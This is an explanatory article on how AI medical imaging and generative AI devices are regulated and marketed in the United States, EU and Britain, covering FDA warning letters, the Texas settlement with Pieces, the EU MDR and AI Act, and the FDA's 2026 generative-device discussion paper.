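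In the letter, the FDA called AlphaPoint both adulterated and misbranded. It objected that RadLogics had supplied no evidence for automatic detection, that the agency knew of no published research supporting it, and that the rates of false positives and false negatives were unknown. It did not allege that the software had missed any particular nodule. A missed nodule could delay a lung cancer diagnosis, and a false alarm could lead to an unnecessary biopsy or operation. The FDA thought the advertising made these risks worse by presenting the software as a replacement for the doctor's first look at the scan.

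The FDA asked RadLogics to immediately stop distributing AlphaPoint for the advertised uses. The company had 15 business days to explain how it would correct the violations and prevent new ones. If it failed to correct them, the FDA could seize the product, seek a court order or pursue fines. The FDA later closed the case with a letter saying that RadLogics appeared to have addressed the violations. This close-out letter was not a clearance, so it did not permit the company to advertise automatic detection.

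### Exer Labs and the limits of an exemption

Exer Scan, a mobile app from Exer Labs, uses AI to analyze how people move. The app had no 510(k) clearance, although Citeline's *AI-Based Screening Tool For Musculoskeletal Issues Gets US FDA Warning Letter* reported that the company's claims went beyond its clearance. Exer Labs had listed the app as "measuring exercise equipment," a 510(k)-exempt category for devices that provide exercise rehabilitation and measure, for example, how far a joint moves.

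Exer Labs' website invited doctors to "Use Clinical AI to Diagnose and Treat MSK Disorders" (disorders of the muscles, bones and joints). It also offered to "screen and treat" patients with Parkinson's disease, tuberculosis and cerebral palsy. In a warning letter dated February 10, 2025 (*Exer Labs, Inc. MARCS-CMS 699218*), the FDA reasoned that measuring an exercise is different from analyzing a patient's data to diagnose a disorder, so the diagnostic claims gave the app a new intended use and ended its exemption. Because Exer Labs had neither a 510(k) nor premarket approval for that use, the FDA called the app misbranded and adulterated.

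The FDA had also inspected Exer Labs in October 2024 and found no established procedures for seven parts of its quality system, including product design, complaints and staff training. Exempt devices in this category still have to meet such requirements. The company changed its software after a customer complained that an update had not installed automatically, but it had no procedure for investigating whether the fault was part of a wider problem. It had sent the FDA plans to fix all seven failings by March 2025. The agency judged three responses inadequate and said it could not yet assess the other four.

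As with RadLogics, the FDA asked the company to stop distributing the product for the unauthorized uses and to reply within 15 business days. It also required another inspection. Exer Scan was still listed as an exempt device after the letter, according to Hogan Lovells' *Complying with FDA GMP rules for AI-enabled diagnostic devices*.

SeniorLife Technologies soon received a similar letter. It had listed its app under the same exemption but offered to "pre-diagnose" mobility and cognitive conditions, including Alzheimer's disease, according to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025). Midjourney's body scanner could lose a comparable exemption in the same way.

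### Pieces and its error rates

Pieces sells software that drafts clinical summaries in hospitals' electronic records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and the company had recently announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

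Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The two limits are equal. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton called the figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they might have deceived hospitals.

Such a low rate is hard to prove. If one summary in 100,000 contained a severe error and the errors were independent, the chance of finding none in 300,000 summaries would be

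0.99999³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that such errors occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 summaries. The checkers would also need a clear definition of "severe" and a way to notice errors that read like ordinary medical facts.

Buyers also can't interpret the number unless they know what the company counted. If a typical summary contained 50 facts, an error rate of one in 100,000 facts would mean that about one summary in 2,000 contained an error. A company that advertised a hallucination rate for AI-drafted radiology reports would have to answer the same questions.

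Texas used its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The law concerns whether sellers mislead customers, so the state did not have to decide whether the software was a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar federal ban on deceptive advertising and expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before making them. FDA clearance would not excuse an invented accuracy figure under either law.

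Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that Texas files with a court. It agreed to define any accuracy measure it advertised and explain how it had calculated the result. Under state law (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*), such an assurance is not an admission of guilt, but breaking it is initial evidence of a violation. The agreement lasts five years, though after one year Pieces can ask the attorney general to end it.

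In a 2024 press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, the Texas Attorney General's office alleged that Pieces had made a series of false and misleading statements. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and said in its own release that the agreement was not a financial settlement. Pieces also told the HIPAA Journal that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. The case ended without a trial, so no court decided whether the advertised error rate was correct.

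### How often marketing and clearance disagree

Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for mismatches between the marketing of 119 devices and their public 510(k) summaries. They screened about 3,500 records of devices that the FDA had cleared between November 2021 and March 2022, and selected devices with substantial software and a public summary.

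| Result | All devices | Radiology devices |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and summary consistent | 96 (80.7%) | 62 (82.7%) |
| Marketing hinted at AI, but the summary did not mention it | 8 (6.7%) | 3 (4.0%) |
| Marketing claimed AI, but the summary did not mention it | 15 (12.6%) | 10 (13.3%) |
| Total | 119 | 75 |

The paper's abstract gives the consistent share as 84%, counting each device with only a hint of AI as half consistent. The overall share also includes 52 devices for which neither the summary nor the marketing mentioned AI. Of the other 67 devices, 23, or about a third, had a mismatch.

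The study compared whether a device's marketing and its FDA summary mentioned AI, not whether its medical claims were true. A company that mentioned AI in both but advertised an uncleared use could still count as consistent. A summary that leaves out the term "AI" also does not prove that the device lacks it or that the FDA's reviewers were unaware of it. Clark and colleagues wrote that they were not suggesting developers sold unsafe devices.

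Some mismatches involved medical claims. The clearance summary for NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system, describes measuring blood flow in the brain and detecting particles in the bloodstream. But its maker advertised "cutting-edge AI" that captured blood flow data "to identify brain illnesses and diseases". Aphinyanaphongs said in AuntMinnie's *Marketing, regulatory summaries may differ with AI tech* that "some AI companies exaggerate what is approved".

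MSKai was more careful when it announced the clearance of its spine-imaging software in May 2025. The software outlines, labels and measures structures on one common type of MRI scan of the lower back. MSKai stated that the product "is not a diagnostic device" and that users must verify its measurements, according to the announcement reproduced in SPINEMarketGroup's *MSKai Spine Imaging Software Receives FDA 510(k) Clearance for Clinical Use* (2025). This fits the evidence for the clearance. According to Innolitics, MSKai compared the software's outlines and measurements with trusted ones for 238 MRI studies from five US sites.

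Even this announcement was inconsistent. Its closing description of the company says the software "identifies, measures, and classifies spinal anatomy and pathologies". Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Clears AI Software for Lumbar Spine MRI Analysis* then credited the product with "pathology detection", citing MSKai. The announcement also leaves out important limits. Innolitics records that the software does not support scans of patients who are pregnant or have tumors, infections, complications after surgery or complex implanted hardware.

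### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Published lists of FDA warning letters show no action against a generative imaging tool in 2025 or the first half of 2026. King & Spalding's *2025 Device Marketing Enforcement Letters* lists Exer Labs and SeniorLife, but no company selling such a tool. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) and its sequel cover 29 letters for January to June 2026, including three left over from 2025. None of the recipients appears to be an AI-imaging company. xAI is not on any of these lists, although Musk invited people to upload scans to Grok. The lists do not cover actions by the FTC or the states.

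One likely reason is that few companies openly sell generative tools for diagnosing scans. Harrison.ai, for example, describes its report-drafting software as investigational, and general chatbots are not sold specifically for diagnosis. The FDA is also still deciding how to regulate generative devices. In August 2026, it asked the public for advice on how to assess their risks and monitor them after sale.

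The FDA's limited capacity may be another reason. According to Covington, the agency issued 59 warning letters about medical devices in 2025, up from 45 in 2024, and only ten cited a new intended use without clearance or approval. Twelve of the 59 concerned breast binders, mostly because their makers had not registered with the agency. The FDA authorized 335 AI devices that year, and companies may make claims about each one on a website, in videos and through sales staff.

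But the FDA can move quickly. In mid-May 2025 it met with the fitness-band company WHOOP about a feature that estimates blood pressure, which WHOOP argued was meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle. The agency sent a warning letter on July 14, about two months later. Mondaq's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* remarked on how quickly the agency had acted despite staff cuts.

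Public letters also leave out cases that the FDA settles privately. If RadLogics had kept its claims offline after the 2016 call, the public might never have learned that the agency had objected to them.

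## The same claims under European and British law

A company's claims about an imaging tool still determine what evidence it needs to sell the tool in Europe, even though it does not need the FDA's permission there. Suppose the company advertises a vision-language model that "finds lung cancer on chest X-rays". A radiologist uploads an X-ray, and the model writes a short paragraph on whether there are signs of cancer and where.

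### Intended purpose and Rule 11

The main EU law is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Software is a medical device under the MDR if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. This "intended purpose" works much like "intended use" in US law. The maker establishes it through the label, instructions, advertising and other promotional statements, so the lung cancer advertisement would make this model a device.

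The MDR would still apply if the model ran on servers outside Europe, because Article 6 covers commercial diagnostic services offered online to people in the EU, even if the service is free.

The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher. The software is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious decline in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

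Read literally, the rule would put almost any cancer tool in Class III, because a missed cancer can kill. In its guidance, the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national regulators, also considers how much the decision depends on the software.

| Patient's situation | Software diagnoses or treats | Software drives the next step | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
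| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Lung cancer probably counts as critical. But doctors cannot confirm it from a chest X-ray. They need a CT scan and usually a biopsy. If the company says the tool helps radiologists decide who needs a CT scan, Class IIb seems the best fit. If it says the tool makes the diagnosis, Class III is more likely.

### Clinical evaluation

The MDR requires a device to achieve the performance its maker intends. Software must also perform repeatably and reliably, which can be difficult for a generative model that may word its answer differently each time. The company could turn off the random variation, or show that the finding stays the same when the wording changes.

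The company then has to carry out a clinical evaluation, which the European Union defines as a continuous process of collecting and assessing clinical data on the device. EU guidance divides the work into three parts for software. For this tool, the company would have to show that:

1. the features the tool looks for on an X-ray are associated with lung cancer
2. the software detects those features accurately and reliably
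3. the results are correct and useful for the patients and doctors it is meant for.

For the third part, the company would need X-rays from suitable patients and a reference standard. A high score on a radiology exam would not be enough. The company would not have to prove that patients live longer, because the MDR's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis.

The data can instead come from studies of another device, but only if the two are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes these thresholds as high. A company would probably struggle to show that a model that writes free text is equivalent to an older program that draws boxes around nodules.

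### Notified bodies and the CE mark

The manufacturer can assess a simple Class I device itself, but a notified body must assess a tool in Class IIa or above. A notified body is an organization, usually a private company, that national authorities have designated to assess devices. MedTech Dive reports that there were 51 in October 2025. The manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees.

The notified body audits the company's quality system and reviews technical files for its devices, including the clinical evaluations. It reviews the file of every Class III device, but for Class IIa and most Class IIb devices it may review only a representative sample of the company's files. If this tool were the company's only product, the notified body would have to review the tool's file.

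If the tool passes, the notified body issues a certificate. The company then signs a declaration that the tool meets the law and adds the CE mark, which lets it sell the tool throughout the EU. Normally, no government agency has examined the evidence by this point. A CE mark provides less assurance on a Class I device, because the maker may have added it without any outside review.

Under Article 5, most of the MDR does not apply to devices that a hospital makes and uses itself, provided that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs and the hospital satisfies several other conditions. A hospital could therefore adapt a model for its own radiologists without going through a notified body, but it could not pass the model on to another organization.

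### The ban on misleading claims

Article 7 bans text, names, pictures and other signs that may mislead users or patients about a device's purpose, safety or performance. It lists four ways of doing this, and the lung cancer tool's maker could easily use any of them:

- claiming a function the tool lacks, such as measuring a tumor's growth
- giving a false impression about diagnosis, for example by implying that a clear result rules out cancer
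- leaving out a likely risk, such as hallucinated findings
- suggesting a use outside the assessed purpose, such as finding tuberculosis.

The last of these resembles the FDA's complaint against RadLogics. Under Article 7, the model's ability to find tuberculosis would be no defense if the company's assessment covered only lung cancer.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies alongside the MDR. It classifies a medical device that uses AI as "high-risk" if a third party must assess it. That would include a Class IIb lung cancer tool, but generally not a Class I device that its maker assesses alone.

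The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check that the training and test data are suitable, and keep technical records. The system must log its activity, allow human oversight, and meet standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act lets the maker combine this paperwork and testing with its work under the MDR, and the same notified body can assess both.

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026. It moved the start date for high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original date was August 2, 2027. Many summaries give December 2, 2027, which is the date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education.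 A tool on sale before its deadline has to comply only if its maker later changes the design significantly.

Medical devices may end up being exempt from most of these duties. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws listed in Section A. Products covered by Section B follow their own laws instead, which the EU can amend to include similar duties. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move medical devices from Section A to Section B, according to Medical Device Network. That vote was a negotiating position, and the question is now part of a wider reform of the MDR.

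### The proposal to revise the device rules

The European Commission proposed this reform on December 16, 2025. It would change Rule 11, limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, and reduce the role of notified bodies for some products.

Lawyers disagree about how much the new Rule 11 would change. In *The EU's 2025 proposal* (2025), Baker McKenzie expects some software to move to a lower class, where it would no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal concludes that almost all medical software would still be in Class IIa or above. A Commission official told RAPS that the aim was to match the class more closely to clinical risk and avoid high classes for software with little effect on patients. COCIR, the imaging industry's trade association, objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that terms such as "inform" and "drive" remain too vague.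 The lung cancer tool would probably still need a notified body, because the disease is so serious.

The reform is not yet law. The Parliament's health committee voted on it on December 3, 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal. *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report from the Council of the European Union, projected that the full Parliament would vote in early 2027. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a final text.

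### The argument over cost and delay

Manufacturers complain that they have to prove the same things twice. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company developing AI that looks for cancer in tissue samples. The device rules already require the company to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, so the trade association sees the AI Act as a second, overlapping set of rules. In *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), the association also argues that Europe should accept a quality audit that several other countries already share, which it says would cut costs and get devices to patients sooner.

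The complaint about delay has official support. According to the Council's report, shortages followed the introduction of the current rules, and manufacturers withdrew some critical devices. The EU has repeatedly extended the deadline for older devices to comply. But Europe is not slower in every respect. Dreyer, the radiologist who criticized the FDA's risk categories, said that companies sold more complete versions of their imaging products in Europe than in the United States.

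CPME, the main association of European doctors, opposes taking medical devices out of the AI Act. In its March 2026 response, it argued that the Act already lets device makers combine the two sets of requirements, and that companies need more guidance and stable laws (CPME, 2026). The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members include companies that earn money from these checks, so it has a financial interest too.

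If the AI Act stopped applying, as proposed, the lung cancer tool's maker would still have to show under the MDR that the tool finds cancer, but might face weaker rules on training data and human oversight. If a tool moved to Class I under the other proposal, its maker would still need a clinical evaluation, but nobody outside the company would have to read it before the tool went on sale. Several member states told the Council they were cautious about the combined effect of the simplifications.

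### The same product in Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules. Great Britain has its own regulations, which date from 2002 and take their risk classes from older EU directives. Those directives were more lenient about software than Rule 11, so some diagnostic programs could go into Class I.

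A company can have its tool assessed by an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, and then add the UKCA mark. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, so a company that had finished the EU process could register the lung cancer tool with the MHRA and sell it there without a second full assessment.

Since 2024 the MHRA has run a test program, the AI Airlock, for products that fit the existing rules poorly. Companies work with the agency, approved bodies and the National Health Service (NHS) to find out what evidence a new type of product needs. The first group included a Philips project that used generative AI to write the summary section of radiology reports. Taking part does not give a company permission to sell its product.

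Larger changes may follow. The MHRA set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare in September 2025. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73% of the 761 respondents to its call for evidence disagreed that the current rules were sufficient. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion.

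The commission published its recommendations on September 10, 2026. The UK government's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes four main ones:

- The MHRA should authorize new AI models in stages, starting with close supervision and tight limits, like a learner driver with L-plates.
- AI devices should have continuous monitoring in everyday use.
- The public should be able to look up safety information about a particular device, including incidents.
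- The MHRA should have stronger enforcement powers.

Staged authorization could get the lung cancer tool to patients sooner, but supervision would have to include people whose X-rays the tool marked as clear. The NHS could check national cancer records to see which of them later developed lung cancer. That would take years for slow-growing tumors, so the first stage would reveal false alarms much sooner than missed cancers.

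Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, particularly welcomed the support for monitoring and said that gaps in the rules had held AI back. ABHI, a medical technology trade association, supported the approach. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the staff and systems to monitor AI safely. The foundation had held workshops with 78 members of the public, who put accuracy first and wanted human oversight.

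None of this has changed the law. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says a cross-government response will follow separately.

### Three differences from the United States

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a higher-risk tool | The FDA | A notified body | An approved body, or a notified body for a CE-marked tool |
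| Evidence the public can usually see | A summary of the company's application | A clinical summary for Class III devices and implants only | Registration details, but no general summary of the evidence |
| A general-purpose model whose maker disclaims medical use | Usually not a device | Usually not a device, but the AI Act has separate rules for the model | Usually not a device |

In the EU, a company that expects a strict review from one notified body can choose another, whereas in the United States it must go to the FDA. Notified bodies therefore have a reason to be quick and accommodating. National authorities supervise them to counter this, and the Commission's proposal would add joint teams of experts from several countries. Some governments have questioned the cost.

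The public can see much less evidence for a Class IIb tool than for one reviewed by the FDA. Anyone can read the study results in the FDA's summary for SMART-B, the breast ultrasound software. The maker of a Class IIb lung cancer tool would have to keep its technical file for at least ten years and show it to authorities on request, but would not have to publish the results. If an authority believes that a device has harmed someone, it must generally help that person obtain the relevant documents, but a patient whose cancer the tool missed would first have to suspect that the tool was at fault.

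If a company advertises that its chatbot finds lung cancer, a disclaimer is unlikely to keep the chatbot from being regulated as a medical device in the United States, the European Union or Britain. Britain's MHRA wrote in 2023 that a language model is likely to be a medical device if its developer claims it can be used for a medical purpose. But a chatbot that its maker consistently sells for general use can stay outside device review.

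The AI Act partly fills this gap. Makers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties don't require anyone to measure how often a chatbot misses lung cancer, but they are more useful to a company that builds a diagnostic product on someone else's model, because the supplier must tell the company about the model's abilities and limits. In the United States, the company may be unable to get this information.

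## The FDA's 2026 proposal to test generative devices as clinicians are tested

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the FDA published on August 18, 2026, suggests one way for companies to learn more about the models inside their products. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it sets no requirements. The FDA states that it is not changing its policy or telling companies what evidence to put in future applications. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

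The main idea is to test generative devices roughly as the medical profession tests doctors, with exams, then supervised practice, then continued checks. The FDA asked the public 26 questions about this and related ideas. It had received more than 500 comments by the October 19 deadline or soon after, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

Many companies had expected draft guidance rather than a discussion paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices generally in 2019 and the key guidance followed years later. Formal policy on generative devices could therefore be months or years away.

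### Why the usual tests do not fit

Makers of older imaging software usually test it on a representative sample of the inputs it will receive. The FDA doubts that this will work for generative devices because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large", as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

The breast ultrasound software SMART-B can describe a lump in only 720 ways. A tool that marked each of 100 findings on a chest X-ray as present or absent could produce 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, even if it always used the same words for each finding.

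A conversation about a scan might also drift beyond a tool's intended use, for example from explaining the word "nodule" to advising on whether to have a biopsy. The FDA is therefore considering testing whole conversations.

The product may also change after the test. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the parts a company might alter, including the model, its built-in instructions, the sources it uses and its safety filters. If the product uses another company's foundation model, that company may update it too. A study done before sale would then describe a version no longer in use.

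### The two risk axes

The FDA's proposed way of judging risk has two axes. One is how far the software directs or takes action. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on it:

- giving information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for future heart disease
- directing someone to act, such as strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care
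- taking action under a clinician's supervision
- taking action with full autonomy.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the hospital ranks high. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

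The table places three imaging tools on these axes as an illustration. The FDA did not assign these placements, and a company could argue for different ones.

| Tool | How far it acts | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Measures a lung nodule on a CT scan | Gives information | Moderate to severe, since a growing cancer could appear unchanged |
| Drafts a chest X-ray report for a radiologist to sign | Between directing action and acting under supervision | Severe for a missed collapsed lung, limited for mild arthritis |
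| Reads the X-ray and issues the report without a radiologist | Acts autonomously | Severe |

The FDA is considering placing measurement functions higher on the harm axis, although they supply only a number, because users often cannot check how the software reached its answer. A radiologist can remeasure a nodule's width on the screen, for example, but cannot check by eye a blood-flow figure that software calculated from hundreds of images.

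The report-drafting tool is harder to classify. The FDA counts assigning a diagnosis as taking action, and a draft may contain a diagnosis, but the radiologist decides whether to keep it. A draft that adds "urgent CT recommended" also directs action more strongly than one that only describes a shadow.

An autonomous reader could use the same model as the drafter and make the same mistakes, but it is riskier because no radiologist would have a chance to correct them. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to ISO 14971, an international standard under which device makers estimate the probability and severity of harm. Less human oversight makes harm more probable.

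The FDA may also treat a tool as riskier if patients use it, because they are less able to recognize a wrong answer. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make strongly worded advice less directive. For tools that tell people whether to seek care, the agency would count both missed emergencies and unnecessary emergency room visits as harm.

Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how the scheme's axes relate to the three existing device classes, or how much evidence it would want for each combination of activity and harm.

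In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, supports using two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. Without them, companies might describe similar products differently, and reviewers would have no common standard for judging them. The Chamber also fears that a small difference in description could bring a much heavier regulatory burden, which would tempt companies to design products to avoid that burden rather than to address the risk.

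The Chamber objects to treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that the risk depends on whether adequate safeguards exist before the output affects a decision about care. Information for a patient to discuss at a future visit is less dangerous than advice to change a medication immediately. The distinction is fair, but it assumes that the visit takes place, and someone who reads that a scan looks normal may never make the appointment.

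### Benchmarking

The FDA's equivalent of a licensing exam is benchmarking, which means running the device through a large set of standard tests outside patient care. The company would test the product in the form it plans to sell. High scores for the foundation model alone would not be enough, because the product's instructions, filters and other parts also affect its answers.

The agency lists ten elements that benchmarks could cover and would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. The examples below show how the elements might apply to a tool that drafts X-ray reports.

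| Element | Example for a report drafter |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Gives a collapsed lung prominence without raising alarms over harmless findings |
| Staying within its scope | Resists requests for treatment advice but does not refuse ordinary X-rays |
| Handling uncertainty | Reports that an image is too poor to read |
| Clinical knowledge | Recommends follow-up that matches current guidelines |
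| Gathering and analyzing information | Considers more than one explanation for a shadow |
| Measurement | Gives the right sizes and units |
| Communication | Uses wording that does not encourage too much trust |
| Reliability | Reports the same findings when it reads the same X-ray again |
| Performance in different groups | Works about equally well for men and women |
| Taking several steps on its own | Waits for a doctor's approval before ordering another scan |

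The case for this approach is that examiners test doctors on a sample of skills and infer the rest, rather than testing them on every patient they might meet. Shared benchmarks would also let reviewers compare products, which is difficult when each company designs its own test.

Test scores are weaker evidence of clinical competence for software than for people. A medical student who can answer hard questions about pneumonia has usually also seen many patients with it, while some models score almost as well on radiology questions without the images as with them. The FDA recognizes that a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions in training, that the questions may have become too easy to separate good products from poor ones, and that the cases may not resemble the patients who will use the device.

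Independent organizations could help by keeping test cases secret and scoring the answers. The FDA would want the people who judge the answers to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, and the same would apply to a language model used as a judge. Innolitics, a consulting firm, favors using language models as judges because they could reduce the cost. Experts might grade 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, and a model checked against their grades could grade the rest. But a judge trained on similar data might overlook the same errors as the device, so human experts would still need to check a sample.

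Lenz thinks the FDA has skipped a basic step by not explaining how to write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary and whose parts keep changing. A company has to decide what its device should do before it can set a passing score.

The Chamber dislikes the FDA's use of "competency" for the whole approach because it could imply that a device has general, human-like ability. The Chamber would rather have companies test specific tasks and report where the device works reliably and where it does not. The FDA's plan already ties the tests to each device's intended use, so the two may disagree less than their wording suggests.

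### Clinical confirmation

A device that passed its benchmarks would then undergo clinical confirmation, which corresponds to supervised practice for clinicians. The FDA describes five methods, ordered by increasing rigor and patient exposure, and does not expect every device to need the most demanding one.

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the device on data from past patients.
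2. In a shadow deployment, the device works on new cases, but the clinicians treating the patients do not see its output.
3. In a standardized patient interaction, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, doctors judge the device's work on real cases.
5. In a prospective study, researchers follow new patients, sometimes after assigning them at random to care with or without the device.

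Actors playing patients would be useful for testing a chatbot but not software that reads X-rays. For a tool that drafts radiology reports, shadow deployment would show how well it performs on a hospital's ordinary mix of patients and scanners without affecting anyone's care. Because radiologists would never see the drafts, it could not show whether they would correct them.

When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests that evaluators compare the device's output with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. A panel is expensive but can catch errors that one doctor would miss. The median-clinician standard is easier to explain, but a device could match that clinician's error rate and still make different kinds of mistakes, such as inventing a lesion that no radiologist would report.

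The agency concedes that these studies may be too small for the usual statistical measures of effectiveness and asks how many cases companies should collect. Lenz writes that the methods themselves are reasonable and have precedents with other devices.

### Monitoring and changes after sale

The FDA suggests three kinds of monitoring for a device on the market. The company could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watch for signs that performance is declining because of changes in the patients, the data or the model. The agency also asks whether other AI programs could do some of this work.

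Companies can already submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the original application. The plan states what the company may change later and how it will test the result. If a change stays within the plan, the company does not need a new application. For generative devices, the FDA is considering requirements that range from recording a change in the company's own files to getting the FDA's permission before making it.

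Such a plan is less useful if the device maker does not know about a change. The FDA therefore asks how a device maker should detect an update to someone else's foundation model. A contract could require the supplier to give notice or keep an old version available. The device maker could also run the same tests every night, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024.

### Voluntary files on foundation models

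The FDA proposes a "Foundation Model Device Master File" to help device makers show what is inside their products. A model's developer could send the agency confidential information about the model's design, training data and known failures in healthcare, along with a commitment to announce updates. A device maker could then refer to the file in its application without seeing the confidential information.

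Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the FDA does something similar for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to tell a drug company what is in them, but the FDA needs to know.

A file would not authorize the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The plan's weakness is that it is voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. Innolitics suggests that openness could attract customers who need FDA authorization, but medical companies may be a small part of a large AI company's business.

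### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before sale

The most disputed question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale if the company promises stronger monitoring afterward.

This could allow much smaller studies. In the earlier example, measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points took roughly 140 X-rays with the finding. Accepting a margin of 10 points would cut that to about 35. For a rare finding, the number of X-rays to search would fall from 140,000 to 35,000, which could save a great deal of money.

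Innolitics makes the strongest argument for the trade. A premarket study tests one version of a product in one group of patients, and the company has to pay for it before earning any revenue, which could bankrupt some companies. Monitoring continues after the product changes and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics expects the trade to save companies money while giving the FDA more evidence. The firm sells help with FDA applications and testing, so it has a commercial interest in how the agency answers.

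The FDA has acknowledged that testing before sale has limits. According to a 2025 Medical Device Network report, the agency said that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in changing, real-world conditions.

But monitoring can be slow to detect a dangerous decline. Suppose a tool that drafts X-ray reports finds 90% of collapsed lungs when it goes on sale, and a later update lowers that to 80%. Hospitals use it on 100,000 X-rays a month, 1% of which show a collapsed lung. Independent doctors recheck a random 1,000 of these X-rays each month.

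The doctors would see about ten collapsed lungs a month. The tool would miss about one of them before the update and two afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors would need about 70 cases, or seven months of checking, to have a roughly 80% chance of detecting the decline. By then the tool would have left about 700 more collapsed lungs out of its drafts, although radiologists would have caught some.

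Repeating the benchmark would be much faster in this example. On a stored set of 140 X-rays showing collapsed lungs, the number missed would rise from about 14 to about 28, and the company could find out on the day of the update. But the stored X-rays would not reveal a problem with a hospital's new scanner, while the doctors' review might. Both methods depend on good evidence of the tool's sensitivity from before the sale, because a drop can't be detected without an earlier measurement.

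Companies also might not keep their promises. Studies that the FDA requires after a device goes on sale often run late, including about 41% of those for breakthrough devices. Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at NYU, welcomed the attention to monitoring but told MedTech Dive that current standards were "still looser than they should be".

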